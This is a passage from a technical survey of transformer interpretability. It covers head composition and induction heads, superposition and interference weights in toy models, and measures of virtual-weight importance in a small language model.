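Elhage and colleagues reported significant K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer induction heads in the two-layer model they studied most closely. They reported no significant Q- or V-composition. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token. When the text contained no earlier copy of the current token, the induction heads attended to a special token at the start and did almost nothing.

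They tested this explanation on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary statistics about which words follow each other are useless there, but the induction heads still attended to the correct tokens. They also checked the weights. If the explanation is right, the OV matrix should copy, and the matrix that compares the current token with the one before the source,

W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E

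should give high scores to matching tokens. Both matrices had strongly positive eigenvalues for all the induction heads. The researchers had picked these heads partly for their large K-composition, but a large product need not have positive eigenvalues, so the check wasn't circular.

They later found a bug in the diagram of composition scores. Their software swapped the order of factors, as they did when calculating eigenvalues, but this can change the Frobenius norm. If A has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and B has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), then AB is zero but BA has norm 1. For K-composition, the software was supposed to calculate ‖W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V‖, but it calculated ‖W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ‖ or a similar rearrangement. (A correct shortcut for the norm is ‖AB‖² = tr(AᵀA BBᵀ), which also needs only small matrices.)

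The mistaken formula measured how much an induction head's query draws on the same part of the stream as the data the earlier head moved. Induction heads need this kind of match, so the diagram highlighted them and hid other connections. In the corrected diagram, the link to the previous-token head is as important as before, but two induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Olah has since written that the bug led the team to misunderstand the induction heads in this model.

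*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reported a more demanding test on another two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer, and also found that the simple circuit was incomplete. The researchers split the inputs of two induction heads into parts, replaced the supposedly irrelevant parts with values from a different text, and measured the model's loss after tokens for which induction is often helpful. Replacing the induction heads' entire input raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The table gives the share of this increase that each hypothesis recovered, for one type of input at a time and for all three together.

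| Inputs kept from the real text | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple circuit: token embeddings for queries and values, previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the full output of the previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

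A more specific hypothesis, which treated those three heads as if they attended only to the current token, still recovered 86%. The previous-token head was therefore part of the mechanism, but the circuit as usually described accounted for about a third of what the induction heads contributed.

*Every Component is a Lookup* reports a similar mixture in GPT-2 small. When the researchers ranked the earlier heads that feed into induction heads, a previous-token head appeared in 98% of cases, with a median rank of 4. Heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token appeared in every case, with a median rank of 2.

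Composition scores can also show when such links form. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks K-composition between first- and second-layer heads through training. In the later stages, the K-composition scores between the future induction heads and first-layer heads outside the induction circuit fall.

Induction heads also exist in much larger models, where they are one of at least two ways to copy. According to *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), large language models copy either token by token or by using information about a whole word. Removing the heads that copy token by token stops the models from copying sequences verbatim. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) extends the analysis to masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens and can use text on both sides. The researchers converted the models to versions without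 layer normalization before reading the weights, and ablated heads separately to find which ones mattered.

### Removing paths by length

Elhage and colleagues ignored virtual attention heads when they analyzed the two-layer model because its V-composition scores were small. But the virtual heads might matter together even if no single one does. No activation corresponds to a virtual head alone, so the researchers couldn't simply set one to zero. Instead, they ran the model several times:

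1. Run the model normally and record every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns frozen. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place.
3. Run it a third time with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run.
4. Repeat step 3 to include longer paths.

The second run leaves only the direct path from each token to the logits. The third adds paths through one head, and the fourth adds paths through two. We can follow the final stream vector at the third position in the three-token example, with the same head in both layers:

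| Run | First head adds | Second head adds | Final vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| 4 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 2) |

The last step changes the final vector by (1, 1), which is what the virtual head wrote in the earlier calculation. In a trained model, the researchers instead compared the loss after each run. Adding the virtual heads reduced the loss only slightly. Most of the improvement over the direct path came from individual heads, and those in the second layer contributed more than those in the first.

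This supports ignoring V-composition in that model, but it isn't evidence against Q- or K-composition, because the induction heads keep their recorded attention patterns throughout, including any contribution from the previous-token head. The order of the runs also matters, because loss isn't a linear function of the logits. The method measures what virtual heads add once all the shorter paths are in place, and they might make a larger difference if some of those paths were missing.

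### Better measures of head composition

The composition score became much less useful in larger models. Researchers often test it on indirect object identification, in which a model given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 small had identified duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first; inhibition heads, which reduce later attention to "John"; and mover heads, which copy the remaining name. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found that pairs of heads with known connections did not reliably have higher composition scores than random pairs.

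They got clearer results by using singular value decomposition to write each head's matrix as a sum of 64 rank-one matrices and scoring these separately. One component of an inhibition head had a score with a mover head five standard deviations above the average for the inhibition head's components. Deleting an inhibition head's highest-scoring component from the weights usually reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%. The method isolated small channels for connections through queries and values, but not for K-composition, the kind of connection that creates induction heads.

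Yamagiwa and colleagues attribute part of the noise to the composition score's dependence on scale. Suppose an earlier head writes in one direction with strength 10 and in another with strength 1, and a later head reads one of these directions and an unrelated third one with equal strength. The score is 0.70 if the shared direction is the strong one and 0.07 if it is the weak one. Their alternative, the projection kernel, compares only the subspaces that the heads write to and read from, and is 1 in both cases.

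To calculate the kernel, we find the smallest angle θ_1 between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, then the smallest angle θ_2 between directions orthogonal to those already chosen, and so on. The kernel is the sum of cos² θ_i, which equals ‖UᵀU′‖² if the columns of U and U′ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces. For 64-dimensional heads, it ranges from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 64 for identical ones.

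For random subspaces, the kernel averages 64²/d, which is 5.33 in GPT-2 small, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The kernel equals the squared composition score of the projection matrices times 64², so this average corresponds to the same 1/√d baseline as before. Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against using the random distribution for strict significance tests, because even the types of weight pairs closest to it have a noticeably different spread.

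In a two-layer attention-only model, the kernel was large only between the strongest induction head and two previous-token heads. The composition score was large for only one of these pairs and gave more weight to unrelated pairs. In GPT-2 small, the two measures ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers similarly, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, which researchers would most want to examine, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19.

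Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the measures by checking whether the highest-ranked pairs contained heads with a known role in the indirect-object task. The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Model | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.395 | 0.265 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.268 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.251 | 0.190 |

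In GPT-2 small, 36 of the 144 heads have a known role, so a random ranking would score about 0.25. The composition score barely beats a random ranking. The kernel does best on connections through queries and keys, where it scores about 0.45. For connections through values it scores only 0.289, and two standard similarity measures do better. The labels come from one task, so a head without a label may still be important, and a measure could lose points for finding real connections that serve some other purpose.

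Head 7 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero), which previous work on the task had not labelled, also has high kernel scores with many earlier and later heads. The scores led Yamagiwa and colleagues to look at its attention pattern, and they found that it attends almost entirely to its own position. Such a head could pass information from earlier heads to later ones, but the residual stream already does this, and they have not yet separated the two contributions.

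All three models have fewer than a billion parameters. Many larger models now use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share key and value weights, and the method may not apply directly to them.

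## Toy models in which the true connections are known

Researchers check virtual weights in GPT-2 small against labels from a single task, so nobody knows the full list of connections the model needs. In a toy model, researchers choose the connections themselves, train a small network to reproduce them through too few dimensions to represent them exactly, and compare the network's virtual weights with the connections they chose. These networks have many large virtual weights that correspond to no intended connection.

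### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image or a reference to a particular person in a text. Researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that a network represents several features at once by adding their directions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. It causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others with overlapping directions appear slightly active too.

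Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in networks small enough to examine completely. The input x lists the values of n features. The network compresses it to a shorter vector h = Wx, where column i of W is the direction of feature i, and then tries to recover the input:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′. Without the ReLU, storing more than d features never lowers this error. The ReLU changes this because it turns negative interference into zero, and a negative bias b can also remove small amounts of positive interference. Superposition still helps only when features are sparse (each is rarely active), because interference from several active features adds up.

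### Five features in a plane

With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs, the trained directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. If every direction has length 1, the matrix WᵀW is

```
[  1      0.309 -0.809 -0.809  0.309 ]
[  0.309  1      0.309 -0.809 -0.809 ]
[ -0.809  0.309  1      0.309 -0.809 ]
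[ -0.809 -0.809  0.309  1      0.309 ]
[  0.309 -0.809 -0.809  0.309  1     ]
```

This is a virtual weight matrix in the usual sense, since W writes the features to the shared space and Wᵀ reads them from it. The correct matrix would be the identity, because each of the five outputs should copy only its own input. But all 20 off-diagonal entries are nonzero, and half of them are nearly as large as those on the diagonal.

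With no bias, the network produces these outputs when the active features have value 1:

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0.309 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309 | 1.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the largest output is for feature 2, which is absent from the input. Such failures add little to the training loss because they are rare. If the features are independent, 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have one and only 2% have more.

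A bias can correct the first row. If the directions have length 1.203 and the bias is −0.447, feature 1 produces 1.447 − 0.447 = 1 at its own output and 0.447 − 0.447 = 0 at its neighbours. But the same feature at half strength comes out as 0.276 instead of 0.5. The trained networks have a slight negative bias, which is a compromise between accuracy at full strength and at lower strengths.

No other arrangement would avoid the overlap. Suppose that n units communicate through d dimensions and each of the n intended weights on the diagonal equals 1. The diagonal of the virtual weight matrix then adds up to n, which can't exceed the sum of its singular values. At most d of these are nonzero, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their squares add up to at least n²/d, and so do the squares of the matrix's entries. After we subtract the diagonal, the root-mean-square size of the remaining entries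 is at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For five features in two dimensions, this is 0.612, which the pentagon attains exactly. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, it is 0.201.

### Why stored connections overlap

Real networks do more than copy features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) describe what happens when a matrix M has to store connections between two layers that are both in superposition, a situation called weight superposition. Let u_j be the direction of feature j in the first layer and v_i the direction of feature i in the second. To store a connection of strength C_ij from j to i, we add C_ij v_i u_jᵀ to M. The virtual weight from feature l to feature k is then

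v_kᵀ M u_l = Σ C_ij (v_k · v_i)(u_j · u_l)

The overlap between two connections is therefore the overlap of their outputs multiplied by the overlap of their inputs. Anthropic writes the map from intended to stored weights as a tensor product. A lifted weight uses the same operation, but in this map neither factor refers to positions.

Suppose both layers use the pentagon and M stores a single connection of strength 1, from feature 1 to feature 1. The virtual weight from feature 1 to feature 3 is −0.809, and the weight from feature 3 to itself is (−0.809)², or 0.654. Storing one connection has created 24 others, some of which may be useful. If the network should also copy feature 3, for example, it already has part of the weight it needs.

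The formula assumes that stored connections sum, which may not always be true. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider a network that must double two features, which share one dimension and have directions +1 and −1. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but adding a separate connection for each would give 2 + 2 = 4, twice the correct weight. They suspect that weights sometimes combine more like a maximum than a sum. If so, we can't simply recover the intended weights with compressed sensing, a family of methods for reconstructing sparse signals from a few linear measurements.

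### Comparing two random seeds

Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat their informal note like preliminary results from a lab meeting. They reinterpret the 2022 network as a circuit that copies each feature and study its virtual weights, U = WᵀW. Their first network has 100 features in 20 dimensions, and each feature is active on 2% of inputs. Of the 10,000 virtual weights, the 100 on the diagonal belong to the intended circuit, and the rest are interference weights.

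They then trained a second network from a different random seed, which changed both its starting weights and its sample of training data. When they plotted each virtual weight in one network against the same weight in the other, the real weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights were independent between the two. They had stopped training early because this best matched earlier observations in a one-layer language model. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights became more structured but still differed between the networks.

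We'd expect this from the symmetry of the task. The features are interchangeable, so relabeling the directions changes which pairs of features overlap but not how well the network performs. Only the diagonal stays the same. The comparison is easy here because feature 17 means the same thing in both networks. To compare the hidden units of two language models, researchers would first have to work out which units correspond.

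In this network, the real weights are also larger than most of the others, so a size threshold might find them. Language models don't seem to be so simple. In Anthropic's 2023 study of the one-layer model, a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, had real and apparent interference weights of overlapping sizes. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues replaced copying with a random circuit,

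y = ReLU(Ax + v)

and trained a network y′ = ReLU(W_up W_down x + b) to imitate it. There are 128 input features, 128 outputs and 16 dimensions between them. The matrix A consists of eight 16 × 16 blocks along the diagonal. About one entry in ten within each block is nonzero, with a value between 0 and 1, and every entry of v is −0.1. Each input feature is active 30% of the time. The true circuit therefore has about 205 connections, while U = W_up W_down has 16,384 entries.

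In this network, real and interference weights overlapped strongly in size, so no size threshold could separate them. But Olah and colleagues had some trouble finding such a case, and the effect did not persist when they trained to convergence. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, tried to replicate the network and got the same pattern consistently only after fixing W_down at random values instead of training it. Such overlap is therefore possible, but we can't tell from these experiments how common it is.

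### Two definitions of an interference weight

Olah and colleagues offer two definitions. Under the first, we split each virtual weight into an ideal weight and a remainder, and the remainder is interference. In a toy model, A supplies the ideal weights. In a real model, we might try to find them by training the virtual weights directly, free of the bottleneck. The second definition looks at what happens when we set one virtual weight to zero:

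ΔL(U_ij) = loss without U_ij − loss with U_ij

A weight is real if removing it raises the loss, and interference if removing it lowers the loss or makes no difference.

The two definitions can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose one input has value 1, the output is linear and everything else about the network is correct. The virtual weight is 0.6 in all three rows below.

| Ideal weight | Interference under the first definition | Squared error with the weight | Squared error without it | Verdict under the second definition |
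|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.16 | 1 | real |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.04 | interference |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 | interference |

The first two weights are equally far from their ideal values, but removing one hurts the network and removing the other helps it. In this setting, a virtual weight is real under the second definition exactly when it lies between zero and twice the ideal weight. The first definition measures how much of a weight is wrong, while the second classifies the whole weight as useful or not.

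The second definition also depends on the data. In the pentagon without a bias, the ideal weight from feature 1 to output 3 is zero and the virtual weight is −0.809. Removing the virtual weight makes no difference when feature 1 is active alone, because the ReLU outputs zero either way. When feature 2 is also active, the weight helps by cancelling the 0.309 that feature 2 would otherwise add to output 3. When feature 3 is active instead of feature 2, the weight does harm by reducing the correct output from 1 to 0.191. The weight's ΔL averages over these cases.

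Both definitions require a lot of computation. Anthropic has trained replacement models with tens of millions of features, and Olah and colleagues worry that researchers may eventually need billions. Even ten million features have 10¹⁴ pairs. The first definition requires storing and training a matrix of that size, and the second requires a separate measurement of the loss for each entry. Training the virtual weights directly might also produce connections that the original network never learned.

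### Cheaper measures

Olah and colleagues therefore tested four measures that need only the virtual weights and simple statistics of the activations. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) proposed two of them in *Circuit Tracing* to discount large virtual weights between features that never activate together. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is a virtual weight's average contribution to its target, counting only the inputs on which the target is active. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) gives more weight to inputs on which the target is strongly active, because a feature's weak activations often have no clear meaning.

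In the formulas below, x_j is the source's activation, y_i is the target's activation, E is the average over the data, and 1(·) equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The last three columns apply each measure to the pentagon, assuming that features are active on 5% of inputs, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that every output is correct.

| Measure | Formula | Real weight | Largest interference weight | Ratio of sizes |
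|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | U_ij | 1 | −0.809 | 1.2 |
| ERA | E[1(y_i > 0) x_j] U_ij | 0.025 | −0.0010 | 25 |
| TWERA | (E[y_i x_j] / E[y_i]) U_ij | 0.667 | −0.020 | 33 |
| Frequency | E[1(x_j > 0) 1(y_i > 0)] | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 20 |

The activation statistics separate the two kinds of weight well because a feature always occurs with itself and rarely with any other. The advantage shrinks as features become more common. If they were active on 30% of inputs, as in the harder network, the last three ratios in the pentagon would fall to 4.1, 5.5 and 3.3.

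These measures also have limitations. Frequency does not depend on the virtual weight, so two features that often occur together get a high score even if they have no connection. Ameisen and colleagues found that some extremely small virtual weights had strong TWERA values, so the measure does more than filter out interference. They also report that TWERA handles inhibition badly. If a source always switches its target off, y_i in the formula is zero whenever x_j is positive, so the score is zero however strong the connection.

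To compare the measures in the harder network, Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They first plotted precision, the share of selected weights that are real, against recall, the share of real weights selected. Recall treats all real weights as equally important, so they replaced it with "loss gain", the sum of ΔL over the selected weights. They considered the results by this measure much more promising. However, ΔL is measured by removing one weight at a time, and the effect of removing several together can differ from the sum.

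In the pentagon, for example, suppose features 1, 2 and 5 are active with value 1, and the bias is zero. Output 3 receives −0.809 from feature 1, 0.309 from feature 2 and −0.809 from feature 5, so the ReLU correctly outputs zero. The output stays at zero if we remove either negative weight, but rises to 0.309 if we remove both. Each negative weight's own ΔL on this input is therefore zero, although the output is correct only if at least one of them remains.

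Arora and colleagues therefore also tested keeping only the highest-ranked weights and setting all the others to zero at once. They compared the four measures with Expected Gradients, which averages gradients over partly removed weights, and with their own method, Matryoshka Attribution, which learns a score for every weight. It repeatedly chooses a random number of weights to keep, partly suppresses the rest and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. Both methods recovered the important weights far better than the four measures did. With one choice of optimizer, Matryoshka Attribution found a subset of weights that gave a lower loss than the complete network, so removing interference can improve a network, at least in this toy setting. But the method needs training data and a chosen loss, so it can't find the real weights from the parameters alone.

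### From toy networks to language models

Elhage and colleagues (2022) say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". One reason is that most of these experiments use independent features, but many features of real text occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, a network can arrange them so that interference strengthens the correct signal instead of adding noise that a ReLU has to remove. It would therefore be misleading to call every overlap in such a network an error.

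Features that never occur together cause a different problem. Olah and colleagues trained a network on two sets of 100 features, with features from only one set active at a time. The weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. When a feature in one set is active, every output in the other set should be zero. A negative weight between the sets lowers the input to the ReLU, which still outputs zero, so the weight causes no error in training, but it would if features from both sets were active together.

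Researchers also disagree about how much superposition language models contain. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its classic evidence and that most neurons can be understood without unpacking. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. inneratom-ai (2026) took the opposing view in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, after measuring 23 open models and finding that larger models need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

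This dispute is mostly about neurons, but interference weights can come from the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, does expect something like superposition in the stream. Even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, the virtual weights between two MLP layers would still pass through the narrower stream, so some would be wrong unless the intended connections fit in a matrix whose rank is at most the stream's width. Whether this happens has to be measured in trained transformers, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports a clear case between tokens and logits.

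Even if we could identify every interference weight in a network, it isn't obvious that we should ignore them. They affect what the network computes, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, can ignore interference weights, or at least that they matter much less than real weights. But they aren't fully convinced, and they say the claim "warrants serious scrutiny". One reason for doubt is that ΔL averages over the training data, so a weight can seem unimportant only because the inputs on which it matters are rare. Features 1 and 3 of the pentagon seldom occur together, but when they do, the network responds most strongly to feature 2, and we couldn't predict this from the diagonal weights alone.

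## Removing virtual weights one at a time in a trained language model

Nobody knows the intended connections of a real language model, but we can still remove a virtual weight and see whether the predictions get worse. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson do this for a one-layer transformer they trained for the purpose at Anthropic. They use Olah and colleagues' second definition, under which an interference weight is useless or harmful to the model. As far as they know, they are the first to find such a weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

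### A model that expands exactly

The model has 2.9 million parameters. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, and its only layer consists of four attention heads followed by an MLP with 1,024 ReLU neurons. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. After training on about 98 million tokens of English and code, it had a loss of 3.38 nats per token on held-out text. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms.) Guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens would give a loss of 8.32 nats, so the weights together reduce the loss by 4.94 nats. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped.

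The model has no biases or layer normalization, so nothing rescales the residual stream between a write and a later read. It marks each position by adding a fixed vector to the token's embedding. Without normalization, every later matrix acts on the token and position vectors separately, and path expansion is exact for everything except the ReLU in the MLP.

The expansion could stop at the MLP's neurons and start again from there. But Turner and colleagues wanted units with clearer meanings, so they used a transcoder instead. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, had shown how to analyze circuits with these. A transcoder has the same form as an MLP layer but is wider:

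z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the vector that the MLP reads and z lists the activations of the transcoder's features. Training minimizes

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ z_i

The first term measures how far the transcoder's output is from the MLP's. The second penalizes feature activity so that few features are active at once. Each feature reads through a row of W_enc and writes through a column of W_dec. The virtual weight between a feature and a later one is the dot product of the first feature's column with the later feature's row.

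Sparse autoencoders, the older method, find features in the vectors before and after an MLP. A connection between two such features still passes through the original neurons, so it varies with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues built transcoders mainly to avoid this. They also multiplied a feature's row by the token embeddings to see which tokens activate it. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to European surnames, mainly Polish ones. In a blind comparison on another model, they found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

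Turner and colleagues' transcoder has 4,096 features and uses JumpReLU, which outputs zero until its input passes a learned threshold. The transcoder doesn't match the MLP perfectly, so the researchers add the remaining error e back at every position, where it changes the logits by W_U e. The expanded model then gives exactly the same output as the original. But no virtual weight accounts for e, and they leave it out of all their scores.

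### Six families of weights

Let W_EP be the 256 × 5,120 matrix that has one column for each of the 4,096 tokens and one for each of the 1,024 positions. The input at each place in the text is a vector with two ones, which pick out a token and a position. Every connection in the expanded model then belongs to one of six families. (The word "tokens" in their names includes positions.)

| Family | Product | Number of weights |
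|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | W_U W_EP | 21.0 million |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | W_U W_OV^h W_EP for each head h | 83.9 million |
| Tokens→Features | W_enc W_EP | 21.0 million |
| Tokens→OV→Features | W_enc W_OV^h W_EP for each head h | 83.9 million |
| Features→Logits | W_U W_dec | 16.8 million |
| QK | W_EPᵀ W_QK^h W_EP for each head h | 104.9 million |

The model has 331,350,016 virtual weights, more than 100 times its number of parameters. Five of the families are linear maps into features or logits. The QK family is bilinear and produces the attention scores. Each input has two ones, so every score is the sum of four QK weights, one for each pairing of the query's token or position with the key's token or position.

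The OV families have to stay fixed even though attention changes with the text, so Turner and colleagues apply the attention pattern to the inputs first. If t_k is the input at position k, head h receives the "moved token"

m_q = Σ_k A_qk t_k

at position q, and the fixed weights then act on m_q. In the "New York City" example, the "York" position attends half to "New" and half to itself, so its moved token has a ½ in the row for each. Multiplying it by the fixed table W_U W W_E gives the head's contribution to the logits, the same −1½, 1 and 2 as before. In Kronecker notation, the head's operator A ⊗ W_U W_OV W_EP becomes (I ⊗ W_U W_OV W_EP)(A ⊗ I). The second factor moves the tokens, and the first is a lifted weight made only of parameters.

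### Two scores for each weight

Turner and colleagues score each weight on effectiveness, which estimates how much it changes the model's predictions, and helpfulness, which measures whether it improves them.

Let *a* be the vector of a weight's contributions to the logits, and p the model's output probabilities. Effectiveness is an estimate of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the predictions with and without the weight:

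effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

This is called the Fisher estimate because Var_p(a) = aᵀFa, where F is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax. The formula contains a variance because adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. A weight w that feeds a single logit contributes sw to it, where s is the activation of the source, and nothing to the others. The estimate then becomes

½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

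where p is now the probability of that one token. For a Tokens→Logits weight, s is 1 if the token or position is present and 0 otherwise. For a feature it is the activation, and for an OV weight it is the head's total attention to the source.

The factor p(1 − p) can make a large weight ineffective. Suppose the source is always active and w = 0.5. If the target has a probability of 0.2, the effectiveness is ½ × 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.02. If its probability is 0.0001, the effectiveness is 1,600 times smaller, and the weight would have to be 40 times as large to be equally effective.

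Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when we remove the weight, the quantity that Olah and colleagues called ΔL. For a weight into a logit, it has an exact formula:

helpfulness = E[log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(target)]

where 1(target) is 1 when the weight's target is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. The logarithm comes from softmax, since lowering one logit leaves more probability for all the other tokens. With w = 0.5 and p = 0.2, the result depends on how often the target is correct:

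| How often the target is the correct next token | Helpfulness (nats) |
|---|---|
| Never | −0.082 |
| 16.4% of the time | 0 |
| 20% of the time | 0.018 |
| 30% of the time | 0.068 |

In the third row, the target is correct exactly as often as the model predicts. Helpfulness then equals the exact KL divergence, which effectiveness estimates and which is never negative. In general, for a weight into a logit,

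helpfulness = E[KL] + w E[s(1(target) − p)]

The second expectation is minus the slope of the loss with respect to w. Training can't reduce this slope to zero for every weight at once, because all 21 million Tokens→Logits weights come from products through a 256-dimensional stream. If training could set each weight independently, all the slopes would eventually reach zero and no weight would be harmful. A positive weight is harmful when the model gives its target too much probability in the contexts where the source is active.

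Turner and colleagues test a weight into a feature by recomputing the feature's activation without that weight and seeing how the change would alter the logits. Unlike TWERA, this captures inhibition, since removing a negative weight can switch a feature on. Removing a QK weight shifts attention between positions. If a head divides its attention equally between two tokens and removing the weight lowers one token's score by 1, that token's share falls from 0.5 to 0.269. The effect on the output is the size of the shift times the difference between what the token contributes and what the head contributes on average, so it is zero if all the tokens contribute the same thing. The QK formula is only approximate when a token occurs more than once in a text.

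Effectiveness takes fairly little compute to measure. For weights into logits, the expectation in the formula doesn't involve w, so one pass over the data gives the statistics for every weight, and the researchers scored all 331 million weights on 537 million tokens. Measuring helpfulness for the other three families takes a lot of compute because each weight needs a separate measurement. It also takes a lot of data, since a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and the average is close to zero. For the random samples, the researchers used a billion tokens per weight.

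They consider effectiveness an improvement on ERA and TWERA because it accounts for whether an effect reaches the output. But the scores are similar in practice, and they think better units would help more than a more precise score.

### A large weight for a continuation that never occurs

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter, which appears in a capitalized paper title in the training text. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Of the three routes to the logits, the direct path (which combines the current token and its position) contributes most to " Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because all three give it a fairly high score.

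The largest Tokens→Logits weight from "IN" is to "utions". This token never follows "IN" in the model's training set, so by the formula above the weight can only do harm, and its measured helpfulness is negative. It does little damage because other paths lower the logit of "utions", and its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

When the weights from "IN" are ranked by effectiveness, "T" comes first and "E" second. The top tokens are all upper-case continuations, which fit the all-capitals texts where "IN" tends to occur. Ranking the weights by helpfulness gives largely the same tokens.

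This example is convincing partly because it needs few assumptions. Both ends of the weight are vocabulary entries, and the product W_U W_E involves neither attention nor the transcoder, so a badly chosen feature can't explain the odd connection.

Size is also a poor guide to effectiveness for the weights from "IN". Their sizes are roughly normally distributed, with a median about a third of the maximum. Their effectiveness spans ten orders of magnitude, and the median is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. But no gap in effectiveness divides the weights into two groups, so any cutoff between effective and ineffective weights is a matter of choice.

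### Three features

One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights make sense without reranking. They promote the East Asian full stop and tokens such as "\xe5\xae", the first bytes of characters that are split into several tokens because the vocabulary is small. Its strongest negative weights suppress Latin-script tokens such as " European" and " fran". The large weights are also helpful, and ranking by effectiveness barely changes the list.

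A second feature responds mostly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights promote Arabic-script tokens, and these weights are ineffective and harmful. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves these down, but it doesn't cleanly separate the remaining helpful weights from the harmful ones. The highly effective weights are mostly helpful, but they include the feature's most harmful ones.

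The third feature is strongly active only on newlines and weakly active on some other whitespace. Its 50 highest activations all occur in blocks of repeated declarations in computer code, and it predicts more newlines and whitespace. We wouldn't guess any of this from the Tokens→Features weights, because the largest positive weights come from positions and the weight from the newline token is small. Several whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights, even though the feature is sometimes active on them.

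The position weights don't matter much, because positions also reach the feature through attention and the two contributions nearly cancel. Across 271 texts, when one rose by 1, the other fell by 0.993 on average. Their sum is roughly constant and never more than about 30% of what the feature needs to become active.

The remaining input comes through attention from earlier tokens, such as "public" and ");". Newlines and other whitespace both receive plenty of it, but the other whitespace tokens have negative direct weights, so the feature needs much more of this input to activate on them. Suppose that attention supplies 5 to both and the threshold is 3. A direct weight of 0.2 brings a newline to 5.2, and a direct weight of −4 brings a tab to 1, so the feature is active only on the newline. The feature therefore detects newlines in code mainly by suppressing other whitespace. The researchers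 found this mechanism because the weights from newline and whitespace tokens rank at the top by both effectiveness and helpfulness.

### How many weights the model needs

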